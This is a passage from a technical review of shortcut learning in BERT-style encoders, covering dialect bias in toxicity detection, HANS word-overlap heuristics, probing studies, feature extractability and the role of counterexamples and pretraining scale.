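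Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, measured the effect of dialect on RoBERTa-large. They fine-tuned it on 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic. The correlation between the toxic label and the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English was 0.41. The classifier was 94% accurate overall, but it flagged 16.8% of the non-toxic tweets in that dialect as toxic.

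The team then ran it on 12,000 tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. It flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison is fair only if both groups are equally likely to write something toxic.

Swear words misled the same RoBERTa classifier far more than dialect did. Their correlation with the toxic label was 0.67, and the classifier flagged as toxic 65% of the non-toxic tweets that contained them. The two cues overlap because people also swear in African American English, often in a friendly way. The study doesn't show how much of the dialect effect would remain in tweets without swearing.

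This cue comes partly from mistakes in the labels, unlike "honestly" in the Yelp reviews. The annotators saw each tweet without its context or information about its author. Zhou, Sap and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate tweets in African American English that were labeled toxic into the English more typical of white Americans. A classifier judged 954 of the 8,260 translations non-toxic. In one of the original tweets, the writer complained to "bruh" about people who are bad at texting. Three of the researchers reviewed 50 of the 954 tweets and on average agreed that 84% should not have been labeled toxic.

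The test labels come from the same annotators, so when RoBERTa flags a harmless tweet that an annotator also called toxic, the test counts this as correct. The true share of harmless tweets in African American English that RoBERTa flags is therefore probably higher than 16.8%.

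## Why does an encoder follow the cue when it also represents the grammar?

BERT makes errors on HANS even though its vectors record which noun is the subject and which is the object. Researchers can read this information out with a probe, a small classifier that takes BERT's vectors as input and predicts a grammatical property. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which probes identified who does an action and who undergoes it with over 90% accuracy. Yet the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MultiNLI got every subject-object swap wrong, and 100 later runs averaged only 19% accuracy.

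### What BERT represents and what it uses

BERT's attention also reflects grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) examined the 144 attention heads in BERT-base, the parallel units that compute its attention weights, and found that some specialise in particular grammatical relations. A probe that combined the attention weights with ordinary word vectors identified the correct grammatical parent for 77% of words (a subject's parent, for example, is its verb).

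Fine-tuning doesn't seem to erase this knowledge. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) compared probe results before and after fine-tuning on MultiNLI and two other tasks and found that the models kept most of their linguistic information.

A fine-tuned model may not use the grammatical information it represents. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) switched off individual attention heads in fine-tuned models. Two heads that seemed to track the semantic roles of words were unimportant for every task in the test suite. The models for RTE, a small inference dataset, and for a sentence-similarity task both relied on another pair of heads, which gave high weights to words that occur in both sentences. These two models seem to rely on word overlap, but the evidence is thin. The team inspected the heads' behaviour by hand on only a few random inputs, and BERT has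 so many redundant heads that switching one off often does no harm even if the model normally uses it.

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may learn to detect a property that BERT never uses. What it finds can also be incomplete. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of this research, notes that probes failed to recover the more distant parts of a sentence's structure. It also notes that BERT handles negation poorly and is insensitive to malformed input.

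### Inductive bias and simplicity bias

Infinitely many rules fit any finite training set, and a learner's inductive bias is its preference among them. In most MultiNLI pairs with full word overlap, the rule "shared words mean entailment" gives the same label as a proper analysis of the grammar, so the training data provides little evidence for choosing one over the other.

The overlap rule gets 89% of those training pairs right, while a correct analysis would get all of them right. If accuracy on the training data were all that mattered, BERT should have learned the grammar. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) therefore separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature matches the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. A model can rely on a highly available feature even when another feature is more predictive.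 *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes image models that relied on a feature with a linear relation to the label instead of a more predictive feature with a nonlinear one.

This tendency is usually called simplicity bias. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarizes it by saying that neural networks converge to the simplest function consistent with the training data, which is the shortcut when there is a spurious correlation. Taken literally, this can't explain the HANS results, because the overlap rule isn't fully consistent with MultiNLI. A looser version, in which networks trade some accuracy for simplicity, fits better.

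The looser version still needs a definition of "simple", and *Sometimes less is more* reports that researchers haven't agreed on one. Some count the straight pieces in the boundary between the labels, while others look for the smallest model that can learn the function. Without an independent measure, the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that the cue is simple is that the network learned it. Two studies from around 2020 avoid this problem by testing each feature separately before letting them compete.

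### Twenty tasks with two correct rules

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) built training sets that fit two rules equally well, then tested which rule the model had learned. Its dataset, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, making 20 tasks.

| Type | Feature | Question about the sentence |
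|---|---|---|
| Surface | Absolute position | Is the first word "the"? |
| Surface | Length | Is it longer than a set number of words? |
| Surface | Lexical content | Does it contain "the"? |
| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? |
| Surface | Orthography | Is It in Title Case? |
| Linguistic | Morphology | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Does it have an adjective? |
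| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it like "Sue is eager to sleep" and not "Sue is likely to sleep"? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "ing" form? |

One task pairs the "ing" question with the order of "the" and "a". These simplified sentences show the design:

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "ing" | "The" before "a" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cat who chased a mouse is purring. | yes | yes | 1 |
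| Training | A cat who is chasing the mouse purred. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | A cat who chased the mouse is purring. | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | The cat who is chasing a mouse purred. | no | yes | 0 |

Every sentence contains "ing", so the model can't just look for it and has to find the main verb. In the real data, the test sentences also use different templates from the training sentences, so the model can't succeed by recognising a template.

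The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels on the test sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it favours neither. If each label has the same number of test sentences and the same number of errors, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5.

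Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. They first trained each model on every feature separately, using data with no competing feature. Most models learned the features almost perfectly, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction. The team excluded results for any feature that a model couldn't learn alone, so the remaining results test which feature a model prefers.

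When a surface rule and a linguistic rule both fitted the training data perfectly, all the models pretrained from scratch mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa-base consistently preferred the linguistic features, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

The team then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples, in which the label follows the linguistic feature and contradicts the surface one. Most models switched to the linguistic rule once the training data contained enough counterexamples.

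| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not fully even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion (public model) | partly at 0% |

In the task that paired irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

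Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent grammatical features early in pretraining but needs far more text before it prefers to use them. The trend from 10 million to 1 billion words supports this well, since those models share an architecture and a mix of sources. The results for the smallest and largest training sets are less certain. The 1-million-word models were also much smaller, with 45 million parameters instead of 125 million. The public model's training text included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia, so the kind of text may have mattered as well as the amount.

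The models' preferences among individual features don't match an everyday idea of simplicity. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length even without counterexamples, although length seems about as superficial as a feature can be. Title case was the hardest surface feature to displace, possibly because it affects nearly every word, like the style cues in the previous section. RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammar when the competing cue was the word "the", even though that cue predicted the label perfectly in training.

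*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) makes a theoretical argument that pretraining on hidden words may offer some protection against single-word cues. A model can predict a hidden word only from the rest of the sentence, so a classifier that relied on the model's prediction at the position of a cue word would depend on the context and not on the cue. But the paper acknowledges that predictions at other positions can still depend on the cue, and that developers normally give a classifier the full sentence with nothing hidden.

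### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

Lovering and colleagues propose that which of two features a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each one after pretraining and on how many counterexamples the fine-tuning data contains.

They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the labels of a dataset if both sides already have the texts. The sender splits the data into blocks. Labels in the first block cost one bit each, because there are two possible labels and nothing to go on. Both sides then train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block more cheaply:

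MDL = n₁ + Σᵢ Σ −log₂ pᵢ(y | x)

Here n₁ is the size of the first block, pᵢ is the classifier trained on the first i blocks, and the inner sum covers the examples in block i + 1. An example adds one bit to the total if the classifier gave its correct label a probability of 0.5, and about 0.015 bits if the probability was 0.99. The total is low if the classifier becomes accurate after a few examples. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) explains that description length therefore reflects both how quickly the classifier learns and how accurate it ends up.

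If s is the spurious cue and t is the target feature, which determines the correct label, then

relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the cue.

Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on sequences of ten numbers, using a small network without pretraining. The cue, always the presence of the number 2, had a description length of about 400 bits. They began with 200,000 sequences and replaced up to half of them with counterexamples.

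| Target feature | MDL(t), thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 176 |
| Has two equal neighbours | 242 |
| First number equals last | 398 |

With the easiest target, the network made no errors on new counterexamples after training on data that contained only 0.1% counterexamples. With the hardest, it kept following the cue even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training data. The two hardest targets have description lengths above the 200,000 bits needed for random guessing. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks, so the description lengths rank the targets by difficulty but don't give the exact differences between them.

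In the main experiment, models classified generated English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Each of the 20 datasets paired a rule of grammar with a cue. For example, the rule might be that a verb agrees with its subject, and the cue might be that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both the cue and correct grammar. The counterexample "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the cue. For each dataset, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model reached an F1 score above 0.99.

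The easier the grammar was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the share of counterexamples required was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 (a model with both an encoder and a decoder) and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammar was easier to extract, models often used it without any counterexamples, even though the cue fit the training data just as well.

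For RoBERTa, most of this relationship seems to come from the cue. The cue's description length alone has a correlation of −0.73 with the required share of counterexamples, almost as strong as the ratio's, while the target's description length has a correlation of only 0.14. This may be because the 20 datasets varied more in how hard the cue was than in how hard the grammar was.

The measure is also closer to the outcome it predicts than the word "probe" suggests. An ordinary probe leaves the pretrained model unchanged, but Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change when they computed description lengths. They found that how quickly a model learns each of two features on its own predicts which one it will use when they occur together. This doesn't explain why one feature is faster to learn, and they say that they haven't shown a causal link. The pattern may extend beyond ordinary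 fine-tuning, since *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference in GPT-2 when rewards replace labels.

The theory makes BERT's failure on HANS unsurprising, because only 0.07% of MultiNLI's training examples contradict the overlap rule, which is less than the smallest non-zero share in these experiments. (The absolute number is larger, at 261 examples compared with about two in a set of 2,000.) The theory could also explain the earlier finding that adding 405 pairs fixed subject-object swaps but hardly helped with passives, if information about passives is harder to extract from BERT's vectors.

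### When the overlap rule appears during fine-tuning

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) looked for the HANS heuristics inside BERT-large at different stages. They fine-tuned it on between 25 and 16,000 MultiNLI examples, using only entailments and contradictions. They turned each test pair into a question, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and trained two probes on the resulting CLS vectors from layer 23 of 24.

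One probe was logistic regression, which learns from the correct labels. The other was Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses no labels and searches for a direction in the vectors along which the "yes" and "no" versions get opposite truth values. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression.

| Fine-tuning examples | MultiNLI | HANS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
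| 25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 8,000 plus 8,000 from HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

The heuristics work on MultiNLI and fail on HANS, so Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux use the difference in the model's performance on the two datasets to measure how much it relies on the heuristics. They conclude that the heuristics are absent after pretraining and appear with more than 1,000 fine-tuning examples.

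The figures support a change between 1,000 and 8,000 examples, but they don't show that reliance grows steadily, since the difference is about the same at 8,000 and 16,000. The HANS score falls to 0.58 and then recovers to 0.72, which the two researchers say they can't fully explain. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI might also make the vectors more informative about MultiNLI-like sentences, which would produce a similar difference without any overlap rule.

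After 16,000 examples, the labelled probe reached 0.72 on HANS while the model's own answers were at chance level. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux infer that the model retains relevant knowledge that its decision rule suppresses. But they trained the probe on labelled HANS examples, and HANS has only 30 templates, so the probe could have learned regularities in the templates. CCS, which is trained without labels, stayed close to 0.5 on HANS in every model fine-tuned only on MultiNLI. It was also unstable on MultiNLI, where three of the five runs at 16,000 examples scored below 0.55 and one scored 0.88.

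### Where the network processes a cue

In the same study, both probes scored below 0.6 in the first 19 layers of the models fine-tuned on 8,000 and 16,000 examples. The difference between MultiNLI and HANS was largest in the last five layers. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding that good and bad runs of BERT-base on HANS diverge only in the last quarter of the network.

Experiments that change a model's internal values can show more than probes about what causes its output. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, come closest to this for an encoder. Without fine-tuning BERT-base, they studied how its vectors distinguish AI-generated text from human text, which differ partly in style. The CLS vectors from all 12 layers together contain 9,216 numbers. For each of six text generators, a probe using a stable set of 45 to 62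 of these numbers reached between 86.5% and 97.2% accuracy.

Copying the selected numbers from an AI text into the vectors of a human text changed the probe's answer 10 to 16 times as often as copying randomly chosen ones, but it still changed only 1% to 8% of the answers. Replacing the same numbers with their averages left accuracy largely intact, so other parts of the vectors must carry the same information. These changes affected the probe's input but not the computation inside BERT. Blicharz and Grunwald describe a 2025 study by Borile and Abrate that did intervene inside a fine-tuned BERT detector. The study suppressed units that responded to topic or style instead of AI authorship, and the detector became more accurate on out-of-distribution texts.

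The most complete account of how a cue leads a model to predict a label comes from a study of GPT-2, which is not an encoder. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, always using one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones. Planting names in 0.3% of the training reviews lowered accuracy by 33 points on reviews where the name pointed to the wrong label. They then replaced the model's internal values for a review containing the cue name with its values for the same review containing a neutral name. They traced the effect to an early layer that retrieves information about the name and a few attention heads in the last layers that convert this information into evidence for a label. Activating this path in reviews with neutral names reproduced 57% to 69% of the cue's effect.

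An encoder may work differently from GPT-2. GPT-2's tokens can't attend to later ones, so information about a name is available only at the name and after it. In BERT, every token can attend to the name from the first layer on, which gives the cue many more routes to the CLS vector.

Experiments on image models also give a reason not to locate a cue in the last layers just because probes detect it there. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks in which some blocks of layers learned from data with a cue and the others from data without it. No single block accounted for the loss of accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and later layers by losing features that would have been useful without it. A probe for the correct label, like the one used on BERT-large, can't distinguish these two processes.

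### How far the explanations agree

Warstadt's and Lovering's teams agree that a model can represent a feature without using it, and that the number of counterexamples needed depends on the model and the cue. Warstadt's team varied the amount of pretraining, while Lovering's took finished models and varied the pair of features. The two accounts would fit together if more pretraining made grammar easier to extract relative to surface features, but neither team measured description length over the course of pretraining.

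The 2025 finding that heuristics are absent before fine-tuning is compatible with the idea that pretraining shapes the preference. A pretrained model has never seen the label "entailment", so it can't have a rule that connects shared words to that label. It could still have a representation from which the rule is easy to learn, and the 2025 probes didn't test for this.

The two accounts conflict more directly with a strong form of simplicity bias, in which networks always choose the simplest rule. If that were true, RoBERTa-base would have followed the word "the" in the MSGS tasks instead of the form of the main verb. One could argue that grammar had become "simple" for RoBERTa after 30 billion words, but then simplicity depends on the pretrained model as much as on the rule.

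Lovering and colleagues suggest a causal test that trains a model on parsing first, to make grammar easier to extract, and then fine-tunes it on the task with the cue. *A Primer in BERTology* mentions an experiment where extra training on parsing made little difference to performance on later tasks. But ordinary test scores would hardly reveal a switch from the cue to the grammar, so the causal test would need a challenge set such as HANS.

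## When do counterexamples, more pretraining or longer training help?

In the MSGS tasks, models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples to follow the grammar instead of the cue. Tu and colleagues looked for the same effect in MultiNLI and Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contain some counterexamples by accident. They compared encoders of two sizes with two amounts of pretraining text, and added a BERT-base that started from random weights.

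The team trained every model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), kept the version that scored best on ordinary validation data, and averaged the results of five runs. The PAWS figures are for the 677 Quora pairs.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
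| BERT-large | 16GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, the model without pretraining scored at chance, and both a larger model and more pretraining text helped. RoBERTa-base beat BERT-large with just over a third as many parameters, so the extra text may have mattered more than model size. However, RoBERTa's pretraining also differed in other ways.

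Scores on PAWS stayed between 36% and 43%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model without pretraining did better than BERT-base, but perhaps only because its answers were more erratic.

### Removing the counterexamples

To find out where the gains on HANS came from, Tu and colleagues sorted MultiNLI's neutral and contradiction examples by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They then removed increasing numbers of examples from the top of the list and retrained the models.

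Removing more of these examples made every model worse on HANS. After 6.4% of the training data (about 25,000 examples) was removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of examples at random made no difference.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from a few counterexamples, but doesn't let it extrapolate to a pattern missing from the fine-tuning data. The first claim is well supported. The second is harder to establish, because removing the counterexamples not only takes away the evidence against the overlap rule but also makes the rule more reliable, since nearly all the remaining pairs with high overlap are entailments. In the MSGS tasks, RoBERTa-base often followed the grammar without any counterexamples, so whether a model needs them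 seems to depend on the cue.

Rajaee and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI, then trained it further on 66,000 examples that a simple word-averaging model had failed to learn or had forgotten. This second stage raised accuracy on HANS non-entailments from 29.3% to 55.9%. Accuracy was still 50.3% when they left out the 782 non-entailments with full word overlap, and 51.1% when they left out all 6,350 with at least 80% overlap. They infer that counterexamples aren't the main reason the method works.

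However, they removed the counterexamples only from the second stage. The model had already seen them in the first stage, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could have managed without them. It does suggest that training on other difficult examples can help a model learn to make better use of counterexamples.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, removed counterexamples to many cues at once, without identifying the cues. One of their methods grouped training examples by their CLS vectors in a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and dropped any example whose label wasn't the most common in its group. They trained RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large on the remaining examples and tested them on examples that also had a less common label for their group. Accuracy was an average of 31.8 points lower than with training on the full data. Putting a few of the dropped examples back helped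 a lot, but further gains required far more of them.

Some of that loss would affect any learner, because the method leaves every group with a single label, including groups whose members share a feature that a good classifier should use.

### How many counterexamples does MultiNLI contain?

Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailments in which every hypothesis word also appears in the premise, while McCoy and colleagues count 261. Rajaee and colleagues count 782 in a subset of the training data, so their full count must be at least that high. The three definitions seem the same, and none of the papers explains why the counts differ.

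Most of the disagreement between the two counts comes from pairs where the hypothesis rearranges or skips words of the premise, breaking only the lexical overlap rule. Tu and colleagues count about 618 of these, or 85% of their examples, while McCoy and colleagues' figures give 189 (261 − 72). The counts are much closer for pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, at about 109 and 72. Decisions about punctuation, capital letters or repeated words could explain some of the disagreement, but this is a guess.

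### Why PAWS is harder to learn

Tu and colleagues also found 247 counterexamples in QQP, which are question pairs that contain exactly the same words but aren't paraphrases. They suspected that this was too few for the kind of sentence in PAWS, and tested this by fine-tuning models directly on each challenge set, with up to 11,990 examples.

All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90% even with all the examples. A model can learn a HANS template from a few sentences and recognise it in the rest, but each PAWS pair may depend on a different detail. In one pair, the first question is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?", and the second swaps "poor" and "rich".

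PAWS sentences are also longer than HANS sentences, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2, and their phrases are nested more deeply, averaging 11.4 levels compared with 7.5. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base became less accurate on PAWS as sentence length and nesting depth increased.

A developer can't tell from one challenge set how many counterexamples they will need. A few hundred were enough to lift the pretrained models well above chance on HANS, but Zhang and colleagues needed about 12,000 added pairs to bring BERT to 85% on PAWS.

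### Training on several tasks at once

Adding counterexamples requires knowing the cue. Tu and colleagues tried a more general remedy, multi-task training, in which one encoder learns from several datasets at once and has a separate classification layer for each. They added SNLI, QQP and PAWS when the target was MultiNLI, and MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS when the target was QQP.

| Model | Training | HANS | PAWS, Quora | PAWS, Wikipedia |
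|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | target only | 62.5% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| BERT-base | multi-task | 68.2% | 45.9% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | target only | 74.1% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | multi-task | 72.8% | 51.7% | 57.7% |

Both models improved on PAWS by five to ten points, with no loss on QQP. On HANS, only BERT improved, almost entirely on the lexical overlap examples (from 75.8% to 89.5%). Its scores for subsequences and constituents rose by less than three points. This fits the counterexample explanation, since most counterexamples in MultiNLI are of the lexical overlap type.

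The models seem to have learned from the ordinary datasets in the extra data, not just from the challenge sets. For QQP, leaving out HANS lowered the PAWS score by 0.6 points, while leaving out MultiNLI lowered it by 3.6. For MultiNLI, leaving out PAWS lowered the HANS score by 3.6 points, and leaving out QQP lowered it by 5.0. Scores varied between runs by almost as much as these drops, so the exact ranking of the datasets is uncertain.

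In a second removal experiment, taking 228 non-paraphrases with full word overlap out of QQP cut the multi-task model's PAWS score from 45.9% to 38.2%, which eliminated most of the gain. Removing either 228 random QQP examples or the 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI lowered it only to 44.3%. The extra datasets seem to have helped BERT make better use of the few counterexamples in QQP.

### Why longer fine-tuning can help

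Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. In Tu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on MultiNLI and QQP levelled off after about three, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth.

This is because the model learns the counterexamples late. The team found that training loss on MultiNLI's non-entailments with at least 80% word overlap took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Accuracy on such examples in the validation data levelled off around epoch 10.

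Arithmetic makes this plausible. With 32 examples per training step, one epoch takes about 12,300 steps, and a counterexample with full overlap appears in roughly one step out of 17. McCoy and colleagues counted eight times as many entailments that fit the overlap rule as counterexamples to it. An example's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Once an ordinary example reaches p = 0.99, it contributes only 0.01, whereas a counterexample with p = 0.05 contributes 3.0. Counterexamples therefore make up a growing share of the remaining loss in later epochs.

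This is a problem for anyone who uses ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. Getting all 727 counterexamples wrong would lower accuracy on the training data by less than 0.2 points, so the score hardly changes while the model learns them.

Later results suggest that the benefit of longer training is less dependable. When Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of 3, BERT-base improved only from 63.9% to 65.8% on HANS, which is about the size of the variation between runs, and RoBERTa-base didn't improve. Their BERT had already done better after 3 epochs than Tu and colleagues' had after 20, so it may have had less room to improve.

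Other details of training can matter just as much. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned the same BERT-base with two training programs. The models scored 83.7% and 84.0% on MultiNLI, but 54% and 69% on HANS. Published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5% at the time. When two papers report different HANS scores for BERT, the difference may therefore come from software settings rather than the method under study.

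### Larger models

Bhargava and colleagues also tested a wider range of model sizes than Tu and colleagues. The table gives HANS accuracy with each of the two programs, and MultiNLI accuracy with the second. ALBERT is a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer.

| Model | Parameters | MultiNLI | HANS, first program | HANS, second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 67.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
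| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 76.3% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 78.4% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 80.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.0% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86.5% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.0% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84.2% | 66.6% | 69.2% |
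| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.5% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy on MultiNLI rose by almost 13 points while accuracy on HANS stayed near chance. HANS accuracy began to improve only with BERT-base. Parameter count alone can't explain this threshold, because ALBERT-base matched or beat BERT-base with a tenth of the parameters.

Size also helps with another cue. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, used the MultiNLI groups based on labels and negation words. Accuracy on the worst group rose steadily as pretrained BERT models got larger, but changed little with size in models that started from random weights. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' emphasis on pretraining.

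A model can get a decent HANS score and still be biased towards entailment. Bhargava and colleagues took MultiNLI training examples on which BERT-base had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. This reduces word overlap, so a model that relies on overlap should choose entailment less often. But BERT-base's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailments and fell by 29 on contradictions. RoBERTa-base's accuracy shifted in the same directions, but by less. The team suggests that the misspellings hid the subtler evidence for non-entailment, so the models relied on the remaining overlap.

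### Robust to new topics, but not to a reversed cue

Tu and colleagues were partly responding to claims that pretraining makes models more robust in general. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on shifts that could easily occur in practice. For example, they trained on short film reviews by experts and tested on long ones by the public, or trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of Japanese ones.

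Pretrained transformers usually lost much less accuracy than older models on text from new sources. In a task that involved rating how similar two sentences are, an older network's score fell by over 35% on sentences from a new source, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI's telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on that genre, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

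That last result is compatible with heavy reliance on cues. The hypothesis-only tests showed that MultiNLI's cues carry over to new genres, so a model that relied on shared words could pass this test and still fail HANS. Hendrycks and colleagues name cues from annotation as one reason models break down on new data.

Larger BERT and ALBERT models also did not have a smaller gap between familiar and new data. This is consistent with the HANS results, since a larger model can learn better from counterexamples without handling new topics any better. More pretraining text seemed to help in both kinds of test. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe, an older set of word vectors, did worse than BERT even though it was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion.

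### Newer encoders

Research on cue reliance still mostly uses the original BERT, and few studies from 2025 and 2026 test newer encoders. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) chose BERT-base for its text experiments "as in most previous works", and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also used BERT. In *UNMASK*, from August 2026, BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning scored only 1.4% on HANS's non-entailed subsequence cases and 5.3% on its non-entailed constituent cases, as low as in 2019.

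*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) reports 79.1% on HANS for DeBERTa-large, an encoder from shortly after RoBERTa. This is within the range of the RoBERTa-large scores from 2020 and 2021.

The best-known recent encoder is ModernBERT, released at the end of 2024. According to *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for Slovak, it comes in two sizes, with 149 million and 395 million parameters, and was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, several hundred times as many as BERT. If the amount of pretraining text is what matters, ModernBERT should need fewer counterexamples than BERT or RoBERTa.

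A newer model design may not help by itself. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) pretrained a ModernBERT on the same French text as an existing model with the older DeBERTaV3 design. The DeBERTaV3 model learned more from the same number of examples and did better on benchmarks overall, while ModernBERT was faster. They compared general performance and did not test reliance on spurious cues.

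One of the few direct tests of ModernBERT concerns a different cue, length. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, fine-tuned it to mark transcripts of people speaking English as a second language. Better speakers tend to say more, so human marks also correlate with word count (the rank correlation is 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings). ModernBERT's marks followed word count more closely than the human marks did, which Gao and colleagues interpret as over-reliance on length. A learner could then raise their mark just by talking for longer.

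The comparison with human marks is sensible but not conclusive. Human marks contain random error, which weakens their correlation with other measures, including word count. A model with less random error could therefore correlate more strongly with word count without relying too much on length. A stronger test would pad the transcripts with repetition and check whether the model's marks go up.

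## How can a cue be found, and reliance on it reduced?

Gao and colleagues checked whether ModernBERT relied on length because they already suspected that cue, and nearly every test in the earlier sections also targeted a suspected cue. Most training methods that reduce reliance on a cue also require the developer to know the cue, so a developer who doesn't know which cues a dataset contains has to find them first.

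### Searching for unknown cues

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates the search for cues. First, an LLM reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be cues. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "never" in the hypothesis.

A program then merges near-duplicates and runs the remaining patterns on the training examples. It splits the examples into two parts and keeps only the patterns that correlate with a label in both. It measures correlation by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For "never" and contradiction in MultiNLI, the ratio is 2.86, so if a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are.

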